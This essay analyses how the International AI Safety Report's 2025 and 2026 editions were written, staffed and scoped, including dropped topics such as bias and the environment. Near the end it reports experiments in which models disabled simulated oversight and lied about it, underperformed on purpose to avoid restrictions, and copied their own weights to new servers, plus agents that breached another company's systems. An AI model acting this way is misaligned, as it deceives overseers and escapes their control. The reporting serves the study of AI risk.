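The three larger publications each came out in time for a summit, in Seoul, Paris and then India. The timing gives ministers a reason to read them, but the writers also have to meet deadlines set by the summits.

Even a yearly schedule proved too slow for the 2025 edition. Work on it ended on 5 December 2024, but before publication OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that did much better than earlier models on hard problems in programming, science and abstract reasoning. Until recently, Bengio had thought such a result on one of the tests was out of reach. He added a note in his own name advising people who read the risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts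 wrote them.

Bengio's team then began publishing shorter reports between editions. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained that significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. Its evidence included results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 subjects. Models from early 2024 answered less than 5% correctly, and the best models of August 2025 answered about 26%. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and found that the number of companies with published plans for managing severe risks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve.

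The Key Updates were produced faster partly because their review was smaller. Both updates list the panel and the senior advisers as contributors, but the acknowledgements name only five individual experts for the first and three for the second, and no companies or civil society groups.

Frequent updates may also unintentionally shift attention towards frontier risks. The first update focused on areas where "especially significant changes" had occurred since January 2025, such as biological risks, cyberattacks and the oversight of AI systems. A hiring system that discriminates as much this year as last year does just as much harm, but there is no change to report. Such a harm could be left until the next full edition, or dropped if the chair narrows the scope. The effect was limited in this case, because the update also covered jobs and reported that overall employment and wages had changed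 little.

Bengio's office released the second edition on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). By then its newest evidence was about two months old. The writers also used new forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and new scenarios from the OECD. This went slightly beyond the original commission, which ruled out new material.

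### The comparison with the IPCC

The Report was "inspired by" the IPCC, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Both aim to give governments a shared account of the science before they negotiate, but they settle their texts very differently. At the IPCC, scientists write a long report from the peer-reviewed literature, and representatives of 195 governments then approve its summary for policymakers line by line (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024).

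| | The Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision on wording | The chair | Governments, for the summary |
| Time needed | About a year | Five to seven years |
| Sources | Published research, with or without peer review | Mainly peer-reviewed research |
| A government that disagrees | Its nominee may add a note | It can withhold approval of a line |

At the IPCC's pace, a review that began after Bletchley would come out between late 2028 and late 2030. It would describe models that nobody had used for years. Climate scientists can accept such a delay more easily because the climate changes less in five years than AI does.

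The Report is also more independent of governments than the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. No government can weaken a sentence in the Report. But its readers have to trust the judgement of a chair chosen by one government, and the chair's mistakes of emphasis are harder to correct.

The IPCC's slow procedure wins commitment from governments. A minister whose own officials approved each line of a summary can't easily dismiss it later, and Pouget and colleagues credit this with bringing the findings directly into national and international policy. The Report, by contrast, carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a minister can praise it and later ignore it without contradicting anything the government has signed.

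It isn't obvious which design would give present harms more attention. With line-by-line approval, governments that care about discrimination could insist on a passage about it, but a government that uses face recognition against its critics could block one. Under the Report's rules, governments can do neither. The chair and the writers decide what to include, so it is at least clear who is responsible if the Report neglects a subject.

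The Report has more in common with the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which Pouget and colleagues describe, than with the IPCC, to which it is often compared. Governments commission the committee's reports, supply data and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The committee has 31 member countries, about as many as the Report's panel. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. The committee's reports also gain authority from resolutions of the UN General Assembly, while the Report's rules provide for no such endorsement.

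The UN-linked body on biodiversity offers a compromise. Governments help decide the scope of an assessment at the start, and they approve the summary with less scrutiny than at the IPCC. Under a similar arrangement for the Report, the chair would no longer choose which risks to cover, but scientists would still decide most of the wording. It would also slow the work down and let governments remove subjects they disliked at the outset.

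### Carnegie's assessment and what has changed since

Pouget and colleagues based their paper on a workshop in July 2024 that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, organised with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. One of the paper's 24 authors had also helped to write the interim version of the report. The group called that version the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but listed four limitations.

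| Limitation in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| It covered only advanced general-purpose AI and left out tools such as face recognition and recommendation algorithms | The same restriction applies, and the range of risks is narrower |
| It dealt only with risks, though many countries care as much about benefits | It still focuses on risks and mentions benefits briefly |
| It involved a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones; the UK alone set the rules and gave the chair full editorial control | The OECD has joined the panel and more organisations review drafts, but the US is missing from the list of nominating countries |
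| It used only published sources, with no channel for confidential data or the public's views | Companies and civil society can comment, but the published rules still provide no channel for confidential data |

The biggest change to the Report has been in who may comment on it, and it has moved further from what critics of its scope wanted. Pouget and colleagues warned that a narrow review could amount to "an implicit prioritization of advanced AI risks on the global stage" and frustrate countries with other concerns, especially those that fear missing out on AI's economic benefits. But they did not recommend a broader Report, because covering more subjects would slow it down and give governments more to disagree about.

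They proposed two reports instead. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, covering benefits as well as many kinds of risk, with governments closely involved as in the IPCC. A separate body, controlled by independent scientists, would publish a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year. The narrow report would then compete less with other concerns, because the broad report would cover them.

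Governments have adopted part of this plan. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025, and Bengio narrowed the second edition partly to complement it. But the panel consists of independent experts rather than government representatives, and its subjects overlap with the Report's. Its first thematic brief, summarised in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dealt with AI agents that had breached another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. Pouget and colleagues wanted the narrower report to cover subjects such as loss of control.

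Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two efforts share some experts so that lessons from each could inform the other, but they warned that close ties could slow or compromise the independent report. A shared chair makes it easy to divide the work, but it also means that a government that turns to one body for a second opinion on the other's findings might be consulting a body led partly by the same person.

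The other part of the plan, a permanent host for the narrow report, has not been achieved. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts. The network of national AI safety institutes had close links to frontier research but few member countries. The OECD had long experience with yearly technical reports, but China is not a member and many countries see it as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive and independent but had less secure funding. They advised the UK to keep its process going until another was ready.

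As of December 2026, a third edition does not appear to have a public date, a named chair or a new host. By contrast, the UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila. The Report still depends on the UK government for its secretariat, and the rules the government published in 2024 do not oblige it to pay for another edition.

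## Who writes, advises and backs the report

Both full editions of the Report begin with a list of the people who worked on them. These lists are relevant to the crowding-out question because an institution sets its agenda partly by choosing its staff. A team with no specialist on energy use, for example, is unlikely to write much about energy.

### Contributors to the two editions

| Role | 2025 | 2026 |
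|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Writers | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Advisers to the chair | none listed | 2 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 | 32 |
| **Total of the above** | **96** | **92** |
| Civil society reviewers (organisations) | 19 | 30 |
| Industry reviewers (organisations) | 14 | 18 |
| Informal reviewers (individuals) | none listed | 71 |
| Secretariat staff | 10 | 14 |

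*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 authors, the same people as in the upper part of the table. The usual figure of "over 100 experts" for that edition must therefore include some reviewers or staff. A press release on PR Newswire described the Report as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts, but only the 33 writers and the chair had the job of writing it.

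Countries and international organisations nominated only the panel, about a third of the experts involved. Yoshua Bengio appointed the writers and senior advisers. Some descriptions exaggerate the governments' role. Mila announced that countries and international organisations had nominated all 96 experts of the first edition, and Bengio's website has a similar sentence about the second. The mistake makes the Report look more representative of the world's governments, and less independent of them, than it is.

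### Where the writers work

| Location of the writer's institution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 11 |
| Continental Europe | 4 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 1 |
| Independent or unclear | 1 | 3 |

These figures reflect where each writer's institution is mainly based, which may differ from the writer's nationality. About two-thirds of the 2026 writers work at American or British institutions, about the same share as in 2025, but the number at British institutions more than doubled while the number at American ones fell by about a third.

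The panel is far more international than the group of writers. Twenty-nine countries had seats on it in 2026, but writers work at institutions in only six of them (Canada, China, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK). Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico have seats, but no writer lists an institution in Africa or Latin America. Experts from these countries can comment on drafts, but the writers, who work in places like Oxford and Stanford, decide what to do with the comments.

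Where the report's writers work probably matters more for some subjects than for others. A chatbot's ability to help a novice grow a virus depends little on the country, but its effect on call-centre jobs in Manila depends on local wages, contracts and labour law, which a researcher in California may know little about. The 2026 reviewers partly make up for the gap, as they include the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, the Kenyan company Qhala and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda.

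The type of employer changed less. In 2025, 17 of the 30 writers worked at universities, compared with 14 of 33 in 2026. The number at think tanks and small research groups rose from 9 to 12. No writer in either edition listed a developer of general-purpose AI as an employer.

### Who left and who joined

Thirteen of the 28 people in the 2025 writing group came back as writers in 2026. Fifteen did not, though three of those reviewed drafts informally. The fifteen include several researchers known for work on the concerns that critics say safety crowds out:

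- Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, who has audited commercial face recognition systems for racial and gender bias.
- Hoda Heidari, of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies fairness in machine learning.
- Emma Strubell, also of Carnegie Mellon, the lead author of an early estimate of the carbon emissions from training language models.
- Chinasa T. Okolo, of the Brookings Institution, who works on AI policy in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South.
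- Shayne Longpre, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has traced the origins and licences of training data.

The fields of the specialists who left closely match the topics that Bengio removed from the second edition. The simplest explanation is that he no longer needed a specialist on carbon emissions, for example, once the environment was out of scope. But the lists don't show why any one person left. Some may have been busy or declined, and Bengio may have wanted new people after the first edition. The change in staff was a result of the narrower scope if he settled the scope before recruiting, but if the specialists had already gone, their absence might have made it easier to drop their subjects.

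Writers from other fields also left before the 2026 report, including Florian Tramèr, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, and Mantas Mazeika, who has worked on tests for catastrophic misuse. The newcomers included Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who works on biosecurity. But they also included Usman Gohar and Tiancheng Hu, who have both published research on bias in AI systems. The 2026 team could therefore have written a section on bias, and leaving it out was a decision about scope.

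The senior advisers changed much less. Of the 24 in 2026, all but Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon had also advised on the first edition. Those who returned include Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights; Vidushi Marda, a human rights lawyer; and Susan Leavy, who studies gender bias in AI. Bengio kept advisers with these interests, who could object to the narrower scope but couldn't overrule him.

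### Sceptics among the contributors

Narayanan was a senior adviser to both editions, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor helped to write them. The two are among the best-known sceptics of predictions that AI will soon escape human control. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread through society, and that governments should make society more resilient to its misuse. The 2026 edition, unlike the 2025 one, has a section on building societal resilience. This fits their view but is weak evidence of their influence, because many people who fear extreme risks also want more resilience.

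On the other side, the senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The 2025 contributors acknowledged that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Having sceptics on the team makes it harder for the others to present a contested claim as settled, because a colleague will object.

But the contributors' range of opinion has limits. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who have argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm companies do today, are not listed as contributors to either edition. They may have refused an invitation or never received one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt some forecasts about advanced AI, but they took part in a review of its safety. Critics who think the whole exercise serves the companies' interests have less reason to join, so they will tend to be missing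 from any such team, however fairly the chair recruits.

Both editions also carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even those of the chair. Kapoor's name on the cover is therefore not proof that he accepts the section on loss of control.

### The claim that nobody influenced the content

The UK government states on its web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It adds that industry leaders gave "valuable input" to the review and that the chair and writers included feedback where needed. Input that changes a text is influence, so the claim of no influence is false if taken literally.

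The government may have meant that no company or ministry controlled the text. That narrower claim is much easier to defend, because Bengio had the final say. Companies and governments could still affect the Report in several ways.

**Officials on the panel.** The panel for the first edition had 30 national members. Going by the employers Bengio lists, at least 15 worked for a ministry, government office or state agency. Eight came from universities or research centres, and three from companies, including Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, whom Japan nominated. The other four came from advisory councils and similar bodies, some of them close to government. Countries can replace their nominees. Ciarán Seoighe, who wrote the dissenting notes in the interim version, was still on the panel in July 2025 but is not listed in the second edition. No public explanation links the change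 to his dissent, and several other countries changed their nominees between the editions.

The UK's panel member is the chief scientific adviser of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department also publishes the Report and runs the AI Security Institute, where nine of the 14 secretariat staff for the second edition worked. The other five worked at Mila, which Bengio founded. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), a Princeton news page celebrating the university's own researchers, called the first edition a "U.K. government report".

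The institute has a stake in the content, because it tests frontier models and the Report reviews how well such tests work. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. As a result, they conclude, dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This unflattering account of testing is some evidence that the institute did not steer the text towards its own interests, although a testing institute could also use the finding to ask for a larger budget.

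Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed only the first, and no Chinese company is listed among the second edition's industry reviewers. A company's reviewers can correct errors about its products, but they can also press for milder wording about its safety measures, and outsiders can't tell which they did.

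The 2026 list of civil society reviewers includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, so the line between industry and civil society reviewers is blurred. The list also includes five organisations that employ writers of the same edition: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. Their reviews were therefore not wholly external. No trade union appears among the reviewers of either edition, even though both editions have a section on the labour market and the TUC had helped to organise the open letter before Bletchley.

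Government influence is easiest to see in the forewords, some of which ministers wrote. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to broaden the subject beyond extreme risks. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he called for fair access to computing power and data.

The rules, like those of most scientific reviews, are based on the idea that experts can listen to interested parties without obeying them. Critics can reply that a chair who needs one government's staff and money may avoid offending it without being asked. The published material can't show how often that happened. Releasing reviewers' comments with the writers' replies would help, but it wouldn't reveal what the writers had decided not to attempt.

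### The interests of the contributors

Under the 2024 rules, the Report should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs", as the UK government put it. Both editions list the employers of the writers and senior advisers. Neither has a declaration of interests in its table of contents, and the contributor lists don't mention grants, shares or paid consultancies, all of which many medical journals require authors to declare.

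A contributor's listed affiliation can omit relevant financial ties. Percy Liang appears among the 2025 senior advisers as a Stanford researcher, but he also co-founded Together AI, a company that sells computing services for open models. Two of the 2025 writers worked at the research group Epoch AI, which created a mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Bengio's late note in that edition used FrontierMath scores, among others, to show how much OpenAI's o3 model had improved. There is no sign that the funding distorted the scores, but readers who knew about it could have judged the scores for themselves.

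Bengio and colleagues list the 71 informal reviewers of the second edition by name only. The list doesn't show, for example, that James Manyika is a senior executive at Google or that Allan Dafoe works at Google DeepMind. Adding employers would be an easy way to come closer to following the rules.

Bengio's interests changed between the two editions. In June 2025, LawZero (2025) announced its launch as a non-profit, founded by Bengio to develop AI that is safe by design. It said it was founded in response to evidence of deception and self-preservation in frontier models. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that its funders include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute, and describes the last two as existential-risk funders. The second edition's list of contributors shows LawZero beside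 Bengio's name but doesn't describe its purpose or funding.

LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions without goals of its own. Goldman reports that Bengio also wants to use it as an independent check on more autonomous systems. Bengio therefore chairs a review of the dangers his organisation exists to address, and of technical safeguards that compete with its approach. LawZero should also find it easier to raise money as governments take loss of control more seriously.

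That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't explain his views, because Bengio began to worry about catastrophic risks after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than two years before he founded LawZero. The UK government knew his views when it appointed him. His public statements also don't always match the scope he chose. He told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or entrench politicians in power, yet the 2026 edition omits the 2025 edition's section on market concentration.

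Yoshua Bengio, whose website still describes him as the Report's chair, has since become more outspoken. The site features an article in which he urges people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies, several of which review the Report. A company that disliked a finding could now cite the article to call the chair biased, although it would be odd to accuse him of working for the industry.

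Coefficient Giving, which helps fund LawZero, has also made grants to Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, each of which employs one of the 2026 writers. Critics could see this as how philanthropic spending on extreme risks shapes an official review. A more innocent explanation, which can be true at the same time, is that few other funders paid for such research in its early years, so anyone looking for experts on it would have found them at these organisations. Finding out whether the funding biased the Report would require comparing how writers with and without such ties treated the same evidence, which is difficult because the writers share responsibility for the text.

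The field is small enough that some of the Report's outside assessors have also worked on it. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer co-wrote the assessment by Pouget and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment published in August 2024, and then helped to write the 2026 edition of the Report. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later reviewed the Report informally and joined LawZero's board. The assessment was published before LawZero existed, and it criticised the Report's process quite freely. Still, a government that wanted an entirely independent opinion of the Report would have to consult people without these ties.

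### The United States and the second edition

The first edition, finished in December 2024 while Joe Biden was still president, names Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as a panel member. The Trump administration initially kept the seat. The UK government's list of Bengio's panel, updated on 4 July 2025, names Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department.

In September 2025, the US administration came out in "strong opposition to any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives" at a UN Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Axios (2025) reported that no American official spoke that month at AI Safety Connect, a New York event about possible "red lines" for AI.

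The US is missing from the countries listed in the second edition, which came out in February 2026. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for an explanation. The administration may have disliked something in the text or wanted to avoid joining another international project. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The second reason seems more likely, given what American officials had told the UN, but nobody has published the American comments on the draft.

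A country that "signs" or "backs" the Report nominates an expert who gives technical feedback and appears on the panel. According to the July 2025 list, the members also agree to share and promote the findings in their own countries. Governments don't approve the text, and none of this commits them to accepting or acting on any finding.

Some accounts give the panel a larger role. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, writes that the panel "shapes the scope of the report". Bengio decides the scope, so this is accurate only if "shapes" means "advises on". The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) better shows what backing involves in practice. It names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, summarises the findings and links to the text, but promises no policy.

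By declining, the US withheld a nominee to the panel and a promise of publicity, but American researchers and companies still contributed. Eleven of the 33 writers work at American institutions, as many as in the UK and more than in any other country. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. An American nominee would probably have changed little of the evidence in the second edition.

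The political loss is greater. Most leading frontier developers are American, so no other government has as much direct power over them. Without a nominee, the Report has no official in Washington whose job includes explaining its findings to colleagues. The withdrawal also casts some doubt on the idea that governments would accept a narrower, more technical report more easily. The US was on the panel for the first edition, which covered bias and the environment, but declined to back the second, which left them out. The presidency changed between the two editions, so the narrower scope may have had nothing to do with the decision.

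## What the 2026 edition left out

The first full edition of the Report had sections on thirteen risks. The second has sections on eight, with six of the old ones removed and one added. The missing subjects include bias, privacy, the environment and market concentration, which critics expect safety-first policy to crowd out. Both editions have the same chair and host government, so comparing them is one of the better ways to test that claim.

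### The two editions compared

The table gives each risk section's length, counted from its first page to the first page of the next section, and its share of all pages on specific risks. It excludes the section on open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which moved from the risks chapter to the risk management chapter.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 pages (6%) | 5 pages (10%) | Kept |
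| Manipulation | 5 (6%) | 7 (14%) | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | 7 (8%) | 7 (14%) | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 (10%) | 7 (14%) | Kept |
| Reliability | 4 (5%) | 5 (10%) | Kept |
| Loss of control | 10 (11%) | 8 (16%) | Kept |
| Labour market | 9 (10%) | 5 (10%) | Kept |
| Human autonomy | none | 7 (14%) | Added |
| Bias | 8 (9%) | none | Dropped |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 (5%) | none | Dropped |
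| Market concentration | 5 (6%) | none | Dropped |
| Environment | 11 (13%) | none | Dropped |
| Privacy | 5 (6%) | none | Dropped |
| Copyright | 5 (6%) | none | Dropped |
| **Total** | **87** | **51** | |

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the scope is narrower than in 2025, when the Report also covered issues "such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Market concentration and the global divide in AI research, which the footnote doesn't list, no longer have their own sections either. The 2025 edition's longest risk section was on the environment, a page longer than the one on loss of control.

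Readers could easily miss the change. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) lists the environment among the new edition's subjects, along with jobs and human autonomy.

### What became of the missing subjects

Some of the material survives elsewhere in the 2026 edition, usually in answer to a different question. The 2025 edition raised two concerns about a market with few suppliers. One was power, since three companies controlled 67% of cloud computing and a handful of developers could end up making decisions that affect everyone. The other was fragility, because a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt banks and hospitals at the same time. The 2026 edition covers the argument about fragility in its chapter on risk management but no longer has a section for the argument about power.

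The 2025 section on the research divide explained why poorer countries fall behind. A top AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. The section also described the "ghost work" of people in those countries who label training data, often in precarious conditions and sometimes while exposed to graphic material. The 2026 edition still reports where developers build notable models (64.5% in the United States and 24.2% in China in 2024), but does so to illustrate how much the world depends on a few of them.

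The 2026 edition also still covers energy, but it leaves out the effect of AI's electricity use on emissions. The 2025 edition examined how much that use harms the climate, and its estimates implied that AI caused between 0.1% and 0.28% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues ask instead whether a shortage of electricity could slow AI down. They expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes, and conclude that supply will probably not hold developers back this decade.

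Privacy lost more coverage than the table shows. The 2025 edition also had six pages on technical methods for protecting it, and the 2026 table of contents lists no equivalent section. The 2026 edition mentions copyright briefly, as something companies may be hiding when they refuse to disclose their training data.

The 2026 edition also cut material from the section on the labour market. The 2025 version described employers who use AI to assign tasks, monitor workers and help decide whom to dismiss, and it cited studies showing that such systems often harm workers' wellbeing. The 2026 version covers jobs, wages, productivity and inequality but not this kind of monitoring. It therefore omits one of the unions' main concerns, dismissal by algorithm, which was among the complaints in the open letter before Bletchley.

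### What the page counts show

The six missing sections took up 38 pages of the 2025 edition, or 44% of its pages on specific risks. The chapters on capabilities and risk management shrank by only four and seven pages. Most of the cuts therefore came from the coverage of specific risks.

Malicious use has 26 pages in both editions, but its share of the risk pages rose from 30% to 51% because the other two categories got shorter. Malfunctions fell from 22 pages to 13, and their share stayed at about a quarter. Systemic risks fell from 39 pages to 12, and their share fell from 45% to 24%.

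The sections closest to extreme risks, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, shrank from 26 pages in 2025 to 22 in 2026, while their share rose from 30% to 43%. A critic can correctly cite the higher share, and a defender the lower page count. Bengio published a shorter Report, and extreme risks did not take over the missing pages, so this was not a simple case of crowding out. The only sections that grew were those on manipulation and reliability, along with the new one on human autonomy.

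The new section also makes it harder to argue that Bengio narrowed the Report to make room for catastrophe, because it deals with present-day concerns. One is that relying too much on AI can weaken people's own skills or judgement. In one study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after using it for three months. The section also covers AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, and cites OpenAI's figure that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 490,000 people, though nobody has shown that chatbots cause these conditions.

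Page counts are a crude measure because a page in one edition may hold more words than a page in the other, and a long section can be less alarming than a short one. They also don't show how many people read each section. They are most reliable in extreme cases, such as when a subject goes from eleven pages to none.

### The reasons Bengio gave

In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that he narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation". He did so because he thinks rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because he wants the Report to complement other work, including that of the UN scientific panel.

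The consultation is hard to assess because the foreword doesn't list who took part or what they asked for. Ministries, AI companies and civil society groups would probably have wanted different things. Even a one-page summary of their answers would show whether anyone who cared about bias or the environment had agreed to the cut.

The argument from uncertainty is better. An official can look up how voice-cloning scams work, but few could judge for themselves whether a laboratory experiment on deceptive AI matters outside the laboratory. An expert review adds more on the second question. But this argument assumes that officials already know and use the evidence on the better-understood risks. If they don't, a review of well-established harms could do more good than a review of uncertain ones, because its readers could act on it immediately.

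The third reason depends on what the UN panel does, but the planning phase of the 2026 edition ended in July 2025, a month before the panel existed. Bengio could have anticipated the panel, since Pouget and colleagues were already discussing drafts of the proposal in 2024, but he could not have known which subjects the panel would choose or how well it would cover them. The 2026 edition came out in February, five months before the panel's preliminary report was due.

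### Whether "emerging" describes a clear set of risks

Bengio and colleagues use "emerging risks" to mean risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whether or not they are new. Some already cause documented harm.

The 2025 experts sorted the same risks differently. They called several harms "already well established", including scams, sexual deepfakes, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. They wrote that evidence was "gradually emerging" for other risks, such as large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The 2026 edition kept fraud and reliability from the established group but dropped bias and privacy, so its selection does not follow the 2025 division. The 2025 experts had already put labour in the same group as biological weapons, although it may look out of place there.

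Uncertainty can't explain the selection either, since the evidence on every subject on the list has large gaps. For example, forecasts of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 ranged from 270 to 930 terawatt-hours.

That leaves the word "frontier", which could mean two things. A risk might count as a frontier risk because it grows as the leading models improve, or because it comes from what a model does when people use it. The table shows whether ten of the fourteen subjects meet each definition. The answers are judgements based on the two editions, and some are debatable.

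| Risk | Grows as leading models improve? | Comes from what models do in use? | In the 2026 edition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake content and crime | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Human autonomy | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Partly | Yes | No |
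| Bias | Not clearly | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | No | No |
| Market concentration | Yes | Mostly no | No |

The first test gives the wrong list of topics. The case for keeping the environment and market concentration would be strongest, because developers have improved their models largely by using more computing power, which takes more electricity and money. The case for keeping fake content would be weaker. Fakes have become more convincing (listeners in one study mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time), but many of the tools criminals use are free or cheap and require no expertise.

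The second test works much better. Emissions come from building and running a model, whatever the content of its output, and market concentration comes mainly from the cost of entry. A report on what AI systems do could reasonably leave emissions to energy agencies and market concentration to competition authorities.

But the second test doesn't explain why bias and privacy are missing. The 2025 edition listed bias and reliability together as malfunctions, and the two can be hard to tell apart. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice to one patient in twenty, that is a reliability problem, which the 2026 edition covers. If the wrong advice goes mostly to patients who write in a particular dialect, it is also a bias problem, and the 2026 edition dropped the section that would have discussed it. AI agents, which act with little supervision, may make reliability more urgent, but they also make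 bias more urgent when they screen job applications.

The most likely explanation is a distinction for which Bengio and colleagues cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. It separates the particular safety risks of frontier AI, such as misuse and loss of control, from "broader AI impacts", including human rights, fairness and privacy, which they leave to other assessments. Here the safety-first framing helped decide which subjects to cut when the Report was shortened. It doesn't explain every choice, since the new edition still covers jobs and human autonomy, which are also broad impacts.

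### How the editions treat bias and loss of control

The 2025 section on bias and the 2026 section on loss of control are both eight pages long, but the evidence in them is very different.

Most of the evidence on bias comes from tests of the outputs of existing systems. Models that screened CVs often favoured the names of white women over those of Black women. Language models responded differently to African American English than to standard American English, and image generators tended to show pilots as men and hairdressers as women. Some examples came from narrower systems, such as healthcare tools that underestimated the needs of patients from marginalised ethnic groups. These tests show that the bias exists, but the section does not estimate how many people have lost a job or a loan because of it.

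Bengio and the other experts called the evidence on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups "nascent and inconclusive", because Black or Hispanic men had the worst results in some tests. They also found it unclear how to measure bias in general, or how to separate a harmful stereotype from a real difference, such as a disease that is more common in one population. Attempts to remove one bias could create another. For example, Google's Gemini produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, possibly because its developers had tried to make its images more diverse. Researchers had barely studied bias by caste or tribe.

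For loss of control there are no cases to count. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The evidence comes from experiments on the abilities a system would need to get that far:

- Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.
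- Some models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.
- One model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers.

The models in such experiments typically failed in basic ways or were easy to catch. They also couldn't reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks.

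Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for losing control of AI. A system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity, for instance with access to a power grid. They report that experts disagree about whether the worst outcome, human extinction, is plausible. They also list what is missing, including detailed accounts of how a disaster would unfold and agreed thresholds for when developers must act.

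Researchers know that bias causes harm but are unsure how large the harm is and which remedies work. They can also describe the worst outcome of losing control of AI, but they don't know how likely it is. An official could use a review of either subject, so uncertainty alone is no reason to review loss of control instead of bias.

A better reason is how quickly the evidence changes. Within a year of the 2026 edition's evidence cutoff, the UN panel was writing about the AI agents that had breached another company's systems, so some of the evidence already came from outside simulated settings. The 2025 edition also reported subtler forms of bias that researchers had found in the previous few months, but a government with a sensible policy on bias in January 2025 would probably not have had to rewrite it a year later.

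### Two forewords with different priorities

Bengio writes in his foreword that the narrower scope makes the Report "more useful and accessible". But India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in his foreword, "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", that the same edition reviews wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". The 2026 edition has sections on labour markets and human autonomy but none on concentration of power. The 2025 edition, which had a section on market concentration, fits his description better.

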